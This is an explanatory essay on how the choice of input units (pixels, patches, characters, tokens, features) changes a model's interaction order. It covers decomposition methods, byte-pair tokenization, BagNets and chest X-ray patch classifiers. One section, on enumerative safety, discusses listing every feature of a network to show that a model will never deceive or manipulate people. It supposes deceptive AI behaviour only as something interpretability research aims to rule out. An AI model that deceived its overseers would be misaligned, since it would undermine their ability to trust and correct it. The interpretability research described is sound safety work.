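# How the Choice of Input Representation Determines Interaction Order

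## Interaction order, input units and enumerative safety

The interaction order of a model is the largest number of inputs that any one of its terms has to combine. A model that adds up a separate contribution from each input has order one. If the effect of one input depends on the value of another, the order is at least two. Statisticians have studied such joint effects since the 1920s, at first in farm trials, and machine-learning researchers now use them to describe how a trained model depends on its inputs. The order depends on what counts as one input. Some AI safety researchers hope to support claims about everything a model might do by listing and checking its parts, and the order limits how many combinations of parts they may have to check.

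Suppose a program classifies greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. It divides each image into 64 patches of 4 by 4 neighbouring pixels, computes a "cat" score for each patch separately, and adds the scores. No patch changes what another contributes, so the classifier has no interactions between patches and is first-order in patches. But the function that scores a patch can be anything. If it is a small neural network whose score rises only when all 16 pixels together form the tip of an ear, the same classifier has order 16 in pixels. Both orders are correct because they count interactions in different units. A unit is whatever one treats as a single input when counting interactions, and a representation is the full set of units in which one describes an input.

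### The definition, and three small cases

Let f be a function of n units x₁, …, xₙ. Its interaction order is the smallest k for which f equals a sum of terms that each depend on at most k units. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (Rieger and Wendland, 2024) uses nearly the same definition in numerical mathematics, where the order is also called "effective dimension". The definition takes the smallest k because a formula can contain interactions that cancel. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁x₂ contains a product of two units, but it equals x₁² + x₂² and so has order one.

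An interaction is a joint effect of several units that is not the sum of effects of smaller sets of them. For two units that take the values 0 and 1, a single number detects it:

D = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

If f is a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂), each value of g and h appears in D once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so D is zero. For example, the sum x₁ + x₂ gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The product x₁x₂ gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no sum of one-unit functions can equal it and its order is two. The exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 and also has order two. Its extension to n bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, has order n because no sum of functions that each use fewer than n bits can equal it.

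Models of order one are called additive models. They need not be linear, since each unit's function can have any shape. In a generalized additive model, the standard statistical version, an analyst can plot each one-unit function as a curve and read off what that unit contributes at every value. Some recent versions fit the curves with neural networks, and others add functions of chosen pairs or larger sets of units. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, describe these extensions as a spectrum along which the model gains higher-order terms and becomes harder to interpret, until it can represent any function. A function of two numerical units can still be plotted as a heat map, but there is no comparable picture for a function of five.

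### Two ways to split a function into terms

The definition does not specify how to find the terms of a given model. The two standard constructions both work from small sets of units to larger ones, subtracting at each step what the smaller sets already account for.

The functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") works with averages. It needs a reference distribution, meaning a statement of how often each input occurs. The constant term is the average output. The term for unit i is the average output given the value of xᵢ, minus that constant. The term for a pair is the average output given both values, minus the constant and the two one-unit terms, and so on upwards. Written in one line, with E[f | x_T] for the average output when the units in T have known values, the term for a set S is

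a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f | x_T], summed over all subsets T of S.

This alternating sum is the inclusion-exclusion formula. When the units vary independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f, so each order has a definite share of that variance.

The formula above assumes independence, which neighbouring pixels or words do not satisfy. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that the formula no longer isolates pure interactions when inputs are dependent. The usual repair is to impose the weaker condition that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own units. For continuous inputs in a bounded box, this condition fixes a unique decomposition if the probability density stays above some positive number everywhere in the box. Ferrere and colleagues construct this decomposition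 explicitly. The density requirement excludes cases in which the order itself is ambiguous. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, then x₁x₂ and x₁² agree on every example, so the data cannot be used to distinguish a second-order model from a first-order one.

The masking decomposition replaces averages with substitutions. Fix one input, and choose a baseline value for every unit, such as grey for a pixel. Let f(S) be the model's output when the units in S keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. The decomposition assigns a number m(T) to every set T of units so that

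f(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

and inclusion and exclusion gives the numbers:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

For a pair this is m({i,j}) = f({i,j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅), the same four-part difference as D. Numerical analysts call this construction the anchored decomposition. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) call it the Möbius transform in *Faith-Shap*, and other machine-learning papers call the numbers m(T) Harsanyi dividends, after a concept in game theory. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) applies the construction to the outputs of neural networks. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), the units are image patches, and one interaction is among patches that together form a head.

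Masking requires the model to give a meaningful output on hybrids of the actual input and the baseline, though it requires no distribution and no independence. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) gives medical examples of how this goes wrong, such as a hybrid patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. The training data contains few or no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them can be arbitrary, but those outputs are still used to compute the interactions.

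*On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) gives a general formula that yields either construction, depending on whether one removes a unit by fixing it at a value or by averaging over it. The two constructions can still assign a function's weight to different terms. The table applies both to functions of two bits. The ANOVA columns assume independent bits that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the masking columns use the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0).

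| Function | ANOVA: variance in one-unit terms | ANOVA: variance in the pair term | Masking: one-unit terms | Masking: pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | all | none | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Product | two thirds | one third | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | none | all | 1 and 1 | −2 |

The product is mostly first-order and the exclusive-or is pure interaction under the ANOVA, whereas masking gives no one-unit terms for the product and two for the exclusive-or. Both results are correct because the size of a term depends on the distribution or baseline that defines it.

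The order is more stable. If a function does not depend on unit j, then in the alternating sum for any set containing j, each subset with j cancels against the same subset without j, and the term is zero. (In the ANOVA this step uses independence.) A sum of functions of at most k units therefore has no terms above size k, whatever the baseline. Rieger and Wendland prove the general version for masking: if some representation of f has no terms for a given set of units and all larger sets containing it, neither does the anchored decomposition. The order is thus the size of the largest set whose term is non-zero, but finding it requires looking across inputs. For example, with baseline (0,0), the product of two bits has a pair term of zero at the input (1,0), so testing that input alone would miss the interaction.

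### The scale of the output

Order also depends on how one expresses the output. For positive x₁ and x₂, the function f = x₁x₂ has order two, while

log f = log x₁ + log x₂

has order one. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable when some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Their example from epidemiology shows how much can hang on this. In a study of lung cancer, smokers without asbestos exposure had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure, and non-smokers exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk. If the two effects add, people with both exposures should have 30.9 times the risk; if they multiply, 221.3 times. The study found 43.1. That is statistically compatible with adding and far below multiplying, so the same data show no clear interaction on the scale of risk and a strong negative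 one on the logarithmic scale. Berrington de González and Cox add that biological evidence to decide between such scales is rarely available.

Some interactions remain under every change of scale. If a transformation t is applied to the output of the exclusive-or, D becomes 2t(0) − 2t(1), which is zero only if t(0) = t(1). The interaction remains because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1, and no change of scale can make a function with such a reversal additive.

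The choice of scale matters in practice for classifiers, which typically compute a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. The cat classifier's scores are additive in patches, but its probabilities generally have interactions among all 64 patches, because a given patch changes the probability a lot when the other patches leave the class uncertain and hardly at all when they make it nearly certain. Below, a classifier's order means the order of its class scores before this conversion, so that differences in order come only from the input units.

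### How many combinations there are to check

There are "n choose k" sets of k units among n. With 100 units, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Without a limit on order, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, roughly 10³⁰. Capping the order makes the growth polynomial instead of exponential. *Learning and Leveraging Anisotropy Parameters in ANOVA Approximation* (2025) notes that the number of terms of order at most k grows like n to the power k. Rieger and Wendland report that the work of approximating a smooth function of fixed low order from samples also grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

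These figures are upper limits, and a particular function may use very few of the sets of variables available to it. The 2025 paper on anisotropy parameters gives the example of a function of nine variables that is a sum of just three pieces, which depend on one, two and three variables. Nine variables allow 512 possible terms, but there is little to inspect if we know in advance which sets contribute nothing. Otherwise we need a way to rule those sets out, and a proven cap on the order rules out most of them at once.

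Enouen and Liu recount that statisticians in the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century often ignored interactions of three or more factors, or assumed them to be zero, because each extra combination of treatments meant another costly experiment. This practice has some support on modern tabular data, where Ferrere and colleagues found that terms of order one and two often captured most of the variance in the outputs of the models they examined. But variance is an average over the reference distribution, so a high-order term can contribute almost nothing to it and still decide the output on inputs that are very rare under that distribution.

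### Enumerative safety

These counts matter for enumerative safety, a proposal in which rare inputs are a central concern. The proposal is to support claims about all of a model's behaviour by listing and checking all its features. A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input, such as whether an image contains a curve or a text contains a famous person's name. Enumerative safety has two founding texts.

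In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but saw no established way to show this. They proposed that a complete list of the model's features would be a large step, because it would allow statements of the form "for every feature of this network, …". Such a list could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They studied an obstacle to making this list, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Listing the neurons would list the features only if each neuron stood for one feature, so under superposition the features have to be recovered by other means.

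Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, points out that a safety claim such as "This model will never lie to us" covers every input, including the worst case and inputs unlike any in training, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution. Olah suggests that enumerating a complete set of features might cover all of a model's behaviour in some sense, but calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and thinks there is a significant chance it won't work.

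The name "enumerative safety" came slightly later. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues and describes it as an ambitious dream. The dream is to use a complete list of a model's features to explain its computations in a way people can understand, which would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. The paper contributed a way to look for the features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list.

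Elhage and colleagues noted that a full list of a model's features would make it easy to establish that no "deceptive behavior" feature exists, but that this "isn't quite what we want". A model that represents the world well will represent deception too, since it needs to do so in order to follow a crime novel or recognize a fraud. They thought it might be worth showing instead that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out some computation. That is a claim about interaction order, because it concerns which features act together, and a list of single features does not settle it. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, met the same limit in practice. It reports features related to safety that influence the model's outputs in the expected ways, but cautions that it has not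 shown any of them to be useful for safety, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding their circuits.

The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mentions an Anthropic sparse autoencoder with 34 million features and says its makers speculated that the underlying model might contain orders of magnitude more. Those 34 million features form about 580 trillion pairs. Most of the pairs presumably do not interact, but an argument that covers all behaviour needs a reason to ignore them. The essay also doubts that checking every feature is a good strategy unless networks consist of features that make sense individually.

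Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing such a complete account. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and cites progress on simpler circuits that remain faithful to the network.

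Anyone who pursues enumerative safety has to decide what to list. The founding texts list features, which Elhage and colleagues say are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A feature therefore resembles a patch in the cat classifier, because it counts as one unit but can depend on many pixels or characters. One could instead count interactions among raw pixels or characters, among patches or words, or among concepts named in advance, and the same model could have a different interaction order for each choice. For which of these units would a low interaction order mean that little remains to be checked?

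## Grouping pixels into patches and characters into tokens

The simplest way to change the units is to merge some of them. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) explain the output of a model that predicts house prices in California. For a house in San Francisco, a method that credits each input separately gave both longitude and latitude a positive effect on the price. When the method could also credit pairs of inputs, the positive effect of latitude vanished, and the combination of the two coordinates, which points to San Francisco, mattered instead. Longitude and latitude therefore interact in this model. Merging them into a single unit, "location", turns that interaction into the effect of one unit without changing the model.

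Statisticians commonly merge inputs in this way. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) allows a single input to be a whole image, sound or video. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) measures how much of a model's variance is due to a group of parameters in the same way as it does for a single parameter.

### What merging does to joint effects

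In the masking decomposition, the joint effect m(T) contributes only when every unit in the set T is present. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses functions that are 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise as building blocks, since any function that depends only on which units are present is a weighted sum of these functions.

Now divide the units into groups that do not overlap, and mask only whole groups. Say that T touches a group if it contains at least one of the group's units. All of T is present exactly when every group it touches is present, so its effect now belongs to that set of groups. Several finer sets may touch the same groups, and their effects then add up. The joint effect of a set B of groups is

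M(B) = Σ m(T), summed over all sets T that touch exactly the groups in B.

Merging units into groups cannot raise the interaction order, because k units belong to at most k groups. It lowers the order if each of the largest interactions has at least two units in the same group.

The guarantee is much weaker in the other direction, from groups to the finer units. A term that depends on k groups may depend on every unit inside them, so a function of order k in groups can have an order in units as high as the combined size of the k largest groups. For example, if the cat classifier had order five in patches of 16 pixels, it could have an order as high as 80 in pixels.

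The functional ANOVA follows the same formula, with functions in place of numbers. The term for a set of groups is the sum of all finer terms that touch exactly those groups. If the units vary independently, these finer terms cannot cancel, because their variances add and are never negative. The order in groups then equals the largest number of groups that any non-zero finer term touches.

*Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (Broto, Bachoc and colleagues, 2018) shows that when units within a group depend on one another but the groups are independent, each set of groups still has a non-negative share of the variance. The share of a set of two or more dependent inputs, however, can be negative. If the model is also additive in the groups, every set containing inputs from more than one group has a share of zero. Broto and colleagues used this result in a nuclear safety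 study with twelve inputs in two independent groups of six, which reduced the number of conditional variances they had to compute from 4,096 to 128.

A first-order claim about patches rules out interactions within almost all sets of pixels. The cat classifier's 1,024 pixels form 2¹⁰²⁴ sets, roughly 10³⁰⁸. Additivity in patches leaves only the sets that lie inside one patch, which number 64 × (2¹⁶ − 1), about 4.2 million. The masking decomposition gives the same count for real images, in which neighbouring patches are not independent.

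### Effects that cancel under masking

The values m(T) can be negative, so they can cancel in a sum. For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)x₃, with input (1,1,1) and baseline (0,0,0), has effects m({1,3}) = 1 and m({2,3}) = −1. If units 1 and 2 are merged, both sets span the groups {1,2} and {3}, whose joint effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Masking whole groups cannot reveal the interaction, because x₁ and x₂ are then always equal and their difference is zero.

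The two groups still interact. At the input (1,0,1), the effect on {2,3} disappears, the effect on {1,3} remains, and the joint effect of the two groups is 1. The function therefore has order two in the groups as well as in the original units. If the three bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interaction between the merged pair and x₃ accounts for half of the function's variance in the ANOVA.

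Researchers usually have to mask patches rather than single pixels in experiments on large images. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, studied image classifiers whose inputs have 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and measuring their interactions would have taken too much computation. They split each image into 16 × 16 patches, treated each patch as one input, and masked a patch by replacing all its pixels with an average value. This method doesn't measure how pixels interact inside a patch. It can also miss an interaction between patches on a particular image if the underlying pixel effects have opposite signs and cancel out. That is a reason to average the size of the effects over many images, as Deng and colleagues did.

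### The same pixels in different groups

Four pixels a, b, c and d, each with the value 0 or 1, can form two patches of two pixels in three ways. The table gives the interaction order of three functions, both in pixels and in each pair of patches.

| Function | Pixels | Patches {a,b} and {c,d} | Patches {a,c} and {b,d} | Patches {a,d} and {b,c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ac | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
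| abcd | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the patches {a,b} and {c,d}, each product in ab + cd lies inside one patch, so the function becomes first-order. The product ac has one pixel in each patch and stays second-order. With the patches {a,c} and {b,d}, ac becomes first-order and ab + cd stays second-order. Both groupings use two-pixel patches, so patch size alone does not determine the order. Square patches of neighbouring pixels lower the order of a model that combines nearby pixels, such as those along an edge, but they do little to lower it for a model that compares the left and right halves of a face.

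Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) note in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that no theory settles whether to use pixels or regions for images, or words or tokens for text. They propose scoring any candidate group by the share of its members' total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. For the function ab + cd, with masking effects computed at the input where all four pixels are 1, the patch {a,b} scores 1 and {a,c} scores 0.

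Zheng and colleagues first tested the score on networks they had trained to reproduce sums of products, so they knew the true interactions. Groups that always appeared whole in the true interactions scored 0.948 on average, and groups that the interactions always split scored 0.013. They then merged words into phrases in film reviews and scored the phrases in language models trained to judge sentiment. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored about 0.74 in both BERT-large and LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which splits the name "Blair Witch", scored 0.425 in BERT-large. These scores suggest that a model's interactions fit some groupings better than others, although even "mesmerizing performances" scored well below 1.

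### How much one patch can hold

An analyst can plot each term of an additive model as a curve if the model's units are single numbers, but a patch is a list of numbers that gets long quickly as the patch grows. Even one colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built image classifiers called BagNets, using three patch sizes. BagNets compute a score for each class from every small square patch and average the scores over the image.

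| Patch size | Pixels | Colour values | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 81 | 243 | 0.16% |
| 17 × 17 | 289 | 867 | 0.58% |
| 33 × 33 | 1,089 | 3,267 | 2.2% |

A model that is first-order in 33 by 33 patches can have order 3,267 in colour values, because each patch contains 33 × 33 × 3 of them. If each colour value has 256 levels, even the smallest patches, at 9 by 9, can take 256²⁴³ forms, roughly 10⁵⁸⁵, which is far too many to go through one by one. Additivity in patches guarantees that distant parts of the image do not interact, but the scoring of a single patch can still be arbitrarily complicated.

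### Patches that overlap

The cat classifier's patches tile the image, so every pixel belongs to exactly one of them. BagNet patches overlap, and most pixels belong to many. BagNet patches are therefore not groups in the sense of the merging formula, and masking one also changes its neighbours.

For four pixels a, b, c and d in a row, the function ab + bc + cd is a sum of one function for each of the overlapping patches {a,b}, {b,c} and {c,d}. If the pixels are instead grouped into the separate patches {a,b} and {c,d}, the function has order two, because the product bc depends on both patches. In a two-dimensional image, a 33 by 33 patch can overlap up to four squares of a grid whose squares are the same size, so a sum over overlapping patches can have order four in the grid squares. The order in colour values is still at most 3,267, because each term depends on at most that many.

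When patches overlap, it is more natural to describe interactions by distance. Brendel and Bethge point out that changes to a BagNet's input have exactly additive effects on the class scores if they are more than one patch width apart. Closer changes can fall within the same patch and interact. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) uses a similar architecture for security, because an attacker who alters one small region of the image can change only a limited number of the local scores.

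Overlap also makes the terms ambiguous. Economists and decision theorists met this problem in models of preference, where a person's liking for a wine may depend on the main course. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the general form, a sum of functions over sets of attributes that may overlap, with the additive model as the case in which every set has one member. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, show that value can "flow" between terms through the attributes they share. For any function g of x₂,

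u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃) = [u₁(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂)] + [u₂(x₂, x₃) − g(x₂)].

In their example, u₁ is 10 for one value of x₂ and 5 for another. If g is −5 and 5 for those values, the new first term is 5 and 10, which reverses the ranking without changing the total. Likewise, one can move any function of the pixels that two patches share from one patch's score to the other's. A map of the patch scores shows how a particular BagNet computes its output, but other maps would give the same output for every image. The interaction order in pixels does not have this ambiguity because it depends only on the function, not on how the function is written.

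### From letters to words

For text, suppose first that a word occupies three fixed positions, and that a model has to recognise "not". Write [x₁ = n] for a test that gives 1 if the first letter is n and 0 otherwise. The model then computes the product

[x₁ = n] × [x₂ = o] × [x₃ = t].

Recognising "not" is third-order in letters. The test is the alternating sum of the outputs over the eight combinations of a right or wrong letter in each position, as in the test D for two units. Only the combination with three right letters gives a non-zero output, so the sum is 1, whereas any sum of functions that each depend on at most two letters would give 0. With the whole word as the unit, recognising it depends on one unit and is first-order.

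Phrases add interactions between words. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect a good sentiment classifier to have an interaction between "not" and the "good" or "bad" it modifies. Recognising "not good" has order two when the inputs are words and order seven when they are letters. Zheng and colleagues use the idiom "raining cats and dogs", which has order four in words because all four are needed to mean heavy rain. Splitting "raining" into "rain" and "-ing" raises the order to five, and splitting the whole idiom into letters raises it to 18.

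Unlike the cat classifier's patches, which always cover the same pixels, words in running text do not occupy fixed character positions. Which characters make up the second word of a sentence, for example, depends on the length of the first. To detect the word "not", a model must therefore also check the characters on either side, to exclude "knot" and "nothing", which raises the order from three to five.

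### How a tokenizer sets its boundaries

Language models usually receive tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) precisely defines byte-pair encoding, the method OpenAI's GPT models use for tokenization. The tokenizer has a prioritized list of rules, each of which joins two particular neighbouring pieces. It starts with every character as a separate piece. It then finds the highest-priority rule that applies anywhere in the text, joins the leftmost matching pair, and repeats these two steps until no rule applies.

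One of their examples has four rules, which join a with b, a with bc, b with c, and ab with c, in that order of priority. On the text abcbcab, the tokenizer first joins both occurrences of a and b, then the b and c that remain in the middle, and finally the first ab with the c after it. The result is abc, bc, ab. The letters bc occur twice in the text, first as part of a longer token, because an a comes before them, and then as a token of their own.

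The rules come from counts on a body of training text, so common words are more likely than rare ones to become single tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Berglund and van der Merwe report that its tokenizer keeps "boat" whole but splits "vessel" into "ves" and "sel". So recognising "boat" is first-order in tokens and recognising "vessel" is second-order, although both are first-order in words.

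A token boundary can depend on the characters after it. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "tokens" as one token but splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". A boundary after the n of "token" therefore reveals that the next letter is not s. The researchers were training a model to predict text one byte at a time, so they had to give it each boundary one byte late to avoid leaking information about the next byte.

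Because of this dependence, the size limit for fixed groups does not hold for tokens. Suppose the text contains only the letters a and b, and the tokenizer's only rule joins two neighbouring a's, so no token is longer than two characters. A model that counts the tokens consisting of a single a is first-order in tokens, because it scores each such token 1 and every other token 0, then adds the scores. A run of a's adds one to this count if its length is odd and nothing if its length is even.

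For texts of two characters, the model outputs 0 for aa and bb, and 1 for ab and ba. That is the exclusive-or, which has order two. For texts of three characters, the alternating sum takes the output for aaa, subtracts the outputs for the three texts with two a's, adds those for the three texts with one a, and subtracts the output for bbb:

1 − (0 + 2 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 2.

The result is not zero, so the order is three. For texts of n characters, the alternating sum is 2 or −2 whenever n is at least two, so the model has order n. A model can therefore add up scores for one- and two-character tokens and still depend on an interaction among all the characters in the text.

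Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, measured how far added text can affect tokenization under GPT-2's merge rules. If the tokenizer applies the rules to unbroken text, adding one character at the front can change token boundaries arbitrarily far to the right. Adding text at the end changes the tokens of at most the last 129 symbols.

Most tokenizers first split the text at spaces, and no merge can cross these boundaries. *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026) includes such boundaries in its definition of the task. A word's tokens then depend only on the letters of that word, so a model that adds up token scores has an order in characters of at most the length of the longest word plus two, for the spaces at its ends. This limit is less useful where spaces are scarce. Berglund and van der Merwe note that Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces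 between words, and that programmers often strip unnecessary spaces from code to make files smaller.

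## Classifiers that add up evidence from patches or words

Before deep learning, the most successful systems for recognising objects in large photo collections were bag-of-features models. They resemble simple document classifiers that count how often each word occurs and ignore word order, but they use clusters of similar-looking image patches in place of words. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, such models reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy, meaning the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for 75% of the images. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets also add up evidence from patches, but use a deep network to score them.

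### How a BagNet classifies an image

A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. Many layers of ResNet-50 compute each value from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the layer below, so the region of the image that affects a value grows from layer to layer. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these operations with 1 by 1 operations, which use a single position and so stop the growth. A value in the top layer then depends on only q by q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33. The model classifies an image in three steps:

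1. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns these features into a score for each class.
3. The model averages each class's scores over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities.

Before the conversion, and apart from a constant, the score for class c is

s_c = (1/N) Σ w_c · φ(x_p), summed over all N patches p,

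where x_p stands for the pixels of patch p, φ(x_p) for its 2,048 features, and w_c for the classifier's weights for class c. Only φ is nonlinear, and it takes one patch at a time, so the score is first-order in patches. A first-order model could also use a different function for each position, but a BagNet applies the same function everywhere and ignores where a patch lies. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore carry more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

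### What the patch scores explain

With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% in the same paper for VGG-16, a popular 2014 network without the patch restriction. Today's networks are much more accurate than all of these, but in 2019 it was surprising that a model with no interactions between distant parts of an image came within 2.5 points of VGG-16.

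The two kinds of model also gave similar class scores, with a correlation of 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. Brendel and Bethge call this only a first hint, since similar scores can come from different computations. They also scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps local textures but destroys overall shapes. VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of the scrambled images correctly, although people find many of them hard to recognise.

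A map of a BagNet's patch scores shows which parts of an image raised the score for a class. For the tench, a large fish, the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up as a trophy. Both VGG-16 and the 33-pixel BagNet classified an image of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple. The BagNet's map showed that its error came from pieces of green cucumber whose edges looked like those of an apple.

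Brendel and Bethge claim interpretability only in a narrow sense, for "the way in which evidence from small image patches is integrated" into a decision about the whole image. The maps do not show how the network computes the score of a single patch. We can see that a patch containing fingers raised the score for "tench", but we have to guess which of the patch's colour values mattered and how they combined.

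One of their experiments suggests that most of the difficulty lies in processing each patch. They replaced every patch score of the 33-pixel BagNet with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that summing the scores only counted the patches above the threshold. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original, but a deep network still had to compute the patch scores.

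### Testing other networks for distant interactions

Distant changes to a BagNet's input have additive effects, so masking several distant patches together lowers a class score by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. In other networks, any difference between the joint drop and that sum comes from interactions among the masked patches.

Brendel and Bethge tested several ordinary networks for interactions between parts of an image. They divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masked about a quarter of the image. They measured the correlation between the drop in the network's output from masking all these squares together and the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. By this measure, VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate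 networks had more.

A high correlation does not prove that a network is additive. If the joint drop were always half the summed drops, the correlation would be perfect even though the patches interacted strongly. Joint effects with opposite signs can also cancel. The results are evidence that distant patches interact more in deeper networks, but they are weaker evidence that such patches hardly interact in VGG-16.

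### Chest X-rays

Patch scores suit medical images because doctors want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) built a chest X-ray classifier with the same structure as the cat classifier. It divides a 512-by-512-pixel image into 64 separate patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The same network, an EfficientNetV2-S, scores each patch on its own for 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and the model averages each label's scores across the patches. They trained it on 223,414 X-rays and compared it with an EfficientNetV2-S that received the whole image.

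They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a finding than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the ten findings for which radiologists had marked the affected areas, the patch model scored 0.907 and the unrestricted one 0.908. The test set had 668 X-rays, so this difference is too small to rank the two models. Over all 14 labels, the patch model scored 0.902 and the unrestricted one 0.911.

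Pneumonia was the exception, where the patch model scored clearly lower. When Wienholt and colleagues enlarged the patches to 128 and 256 pixels, the pneumonia score improved, but the average over all labels barely changed. They also expect the model to struggle with lung congestion, which often shows up as an enlarged heart together with cloudy areas in both lungs, because no single patch contains all of these signs. On a set of everyday photographs with several objects in each, the gap between the patch model and the unrestricted network was slightly larger than on X-rays.

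As with the tench, the patch scores revealed a shortcut. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the high scores followed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that although the scores show where the evidence is, the classifier applied to each patch "remain[s] a black box". Each patch has 4,096 pixels, so the model's interaction order, measured in pixels, can be as high as 4,096.

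*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) adapts a BagNet to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, by combining it with a method that compares patches with typical examples. The paper reports that the model performs comparably to leading models without such restrictions.

### Transformers that mix their patches

Most recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which also divide an image into patches and represent each one by a list of numbers, called its embedding. But in every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each embedding with information from the others. By the last layer, the top-left patch's embedding can depend on the whole image, so adding up scores from these embeddings does not make a model additive in patches.

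In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) call their medical classifier "patch-additive" in this weaker sense. It computes a weighted sum of the last-layer embeddings and applies a linear classifier to the result. On four sets of scans, it was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a standard vision transformer. However, as Zhang and colleagues stress, attention has already mixed the patches before this sum, and they add a separate module to estimate which parts of the image an embedding drew on. The weights create further interactions because they sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure what a model loses when its patches cannot interact.

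Maps of scores from mixed embeddings can also be misleading. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the final classifiers of many vision transformers to the embeddings of individual patches and checked whether patches on the object scored higher for the correct class, on average, than patches in the background. They did in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a common model. For DeiT-S/16, which has a similar design but different training, they did in only 1.4%, so the background nearly always scored higher. Both models classify images accurately. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that, for a simple task, a small transformer can carry out the best possible classification rule with either pattern of patch scores.

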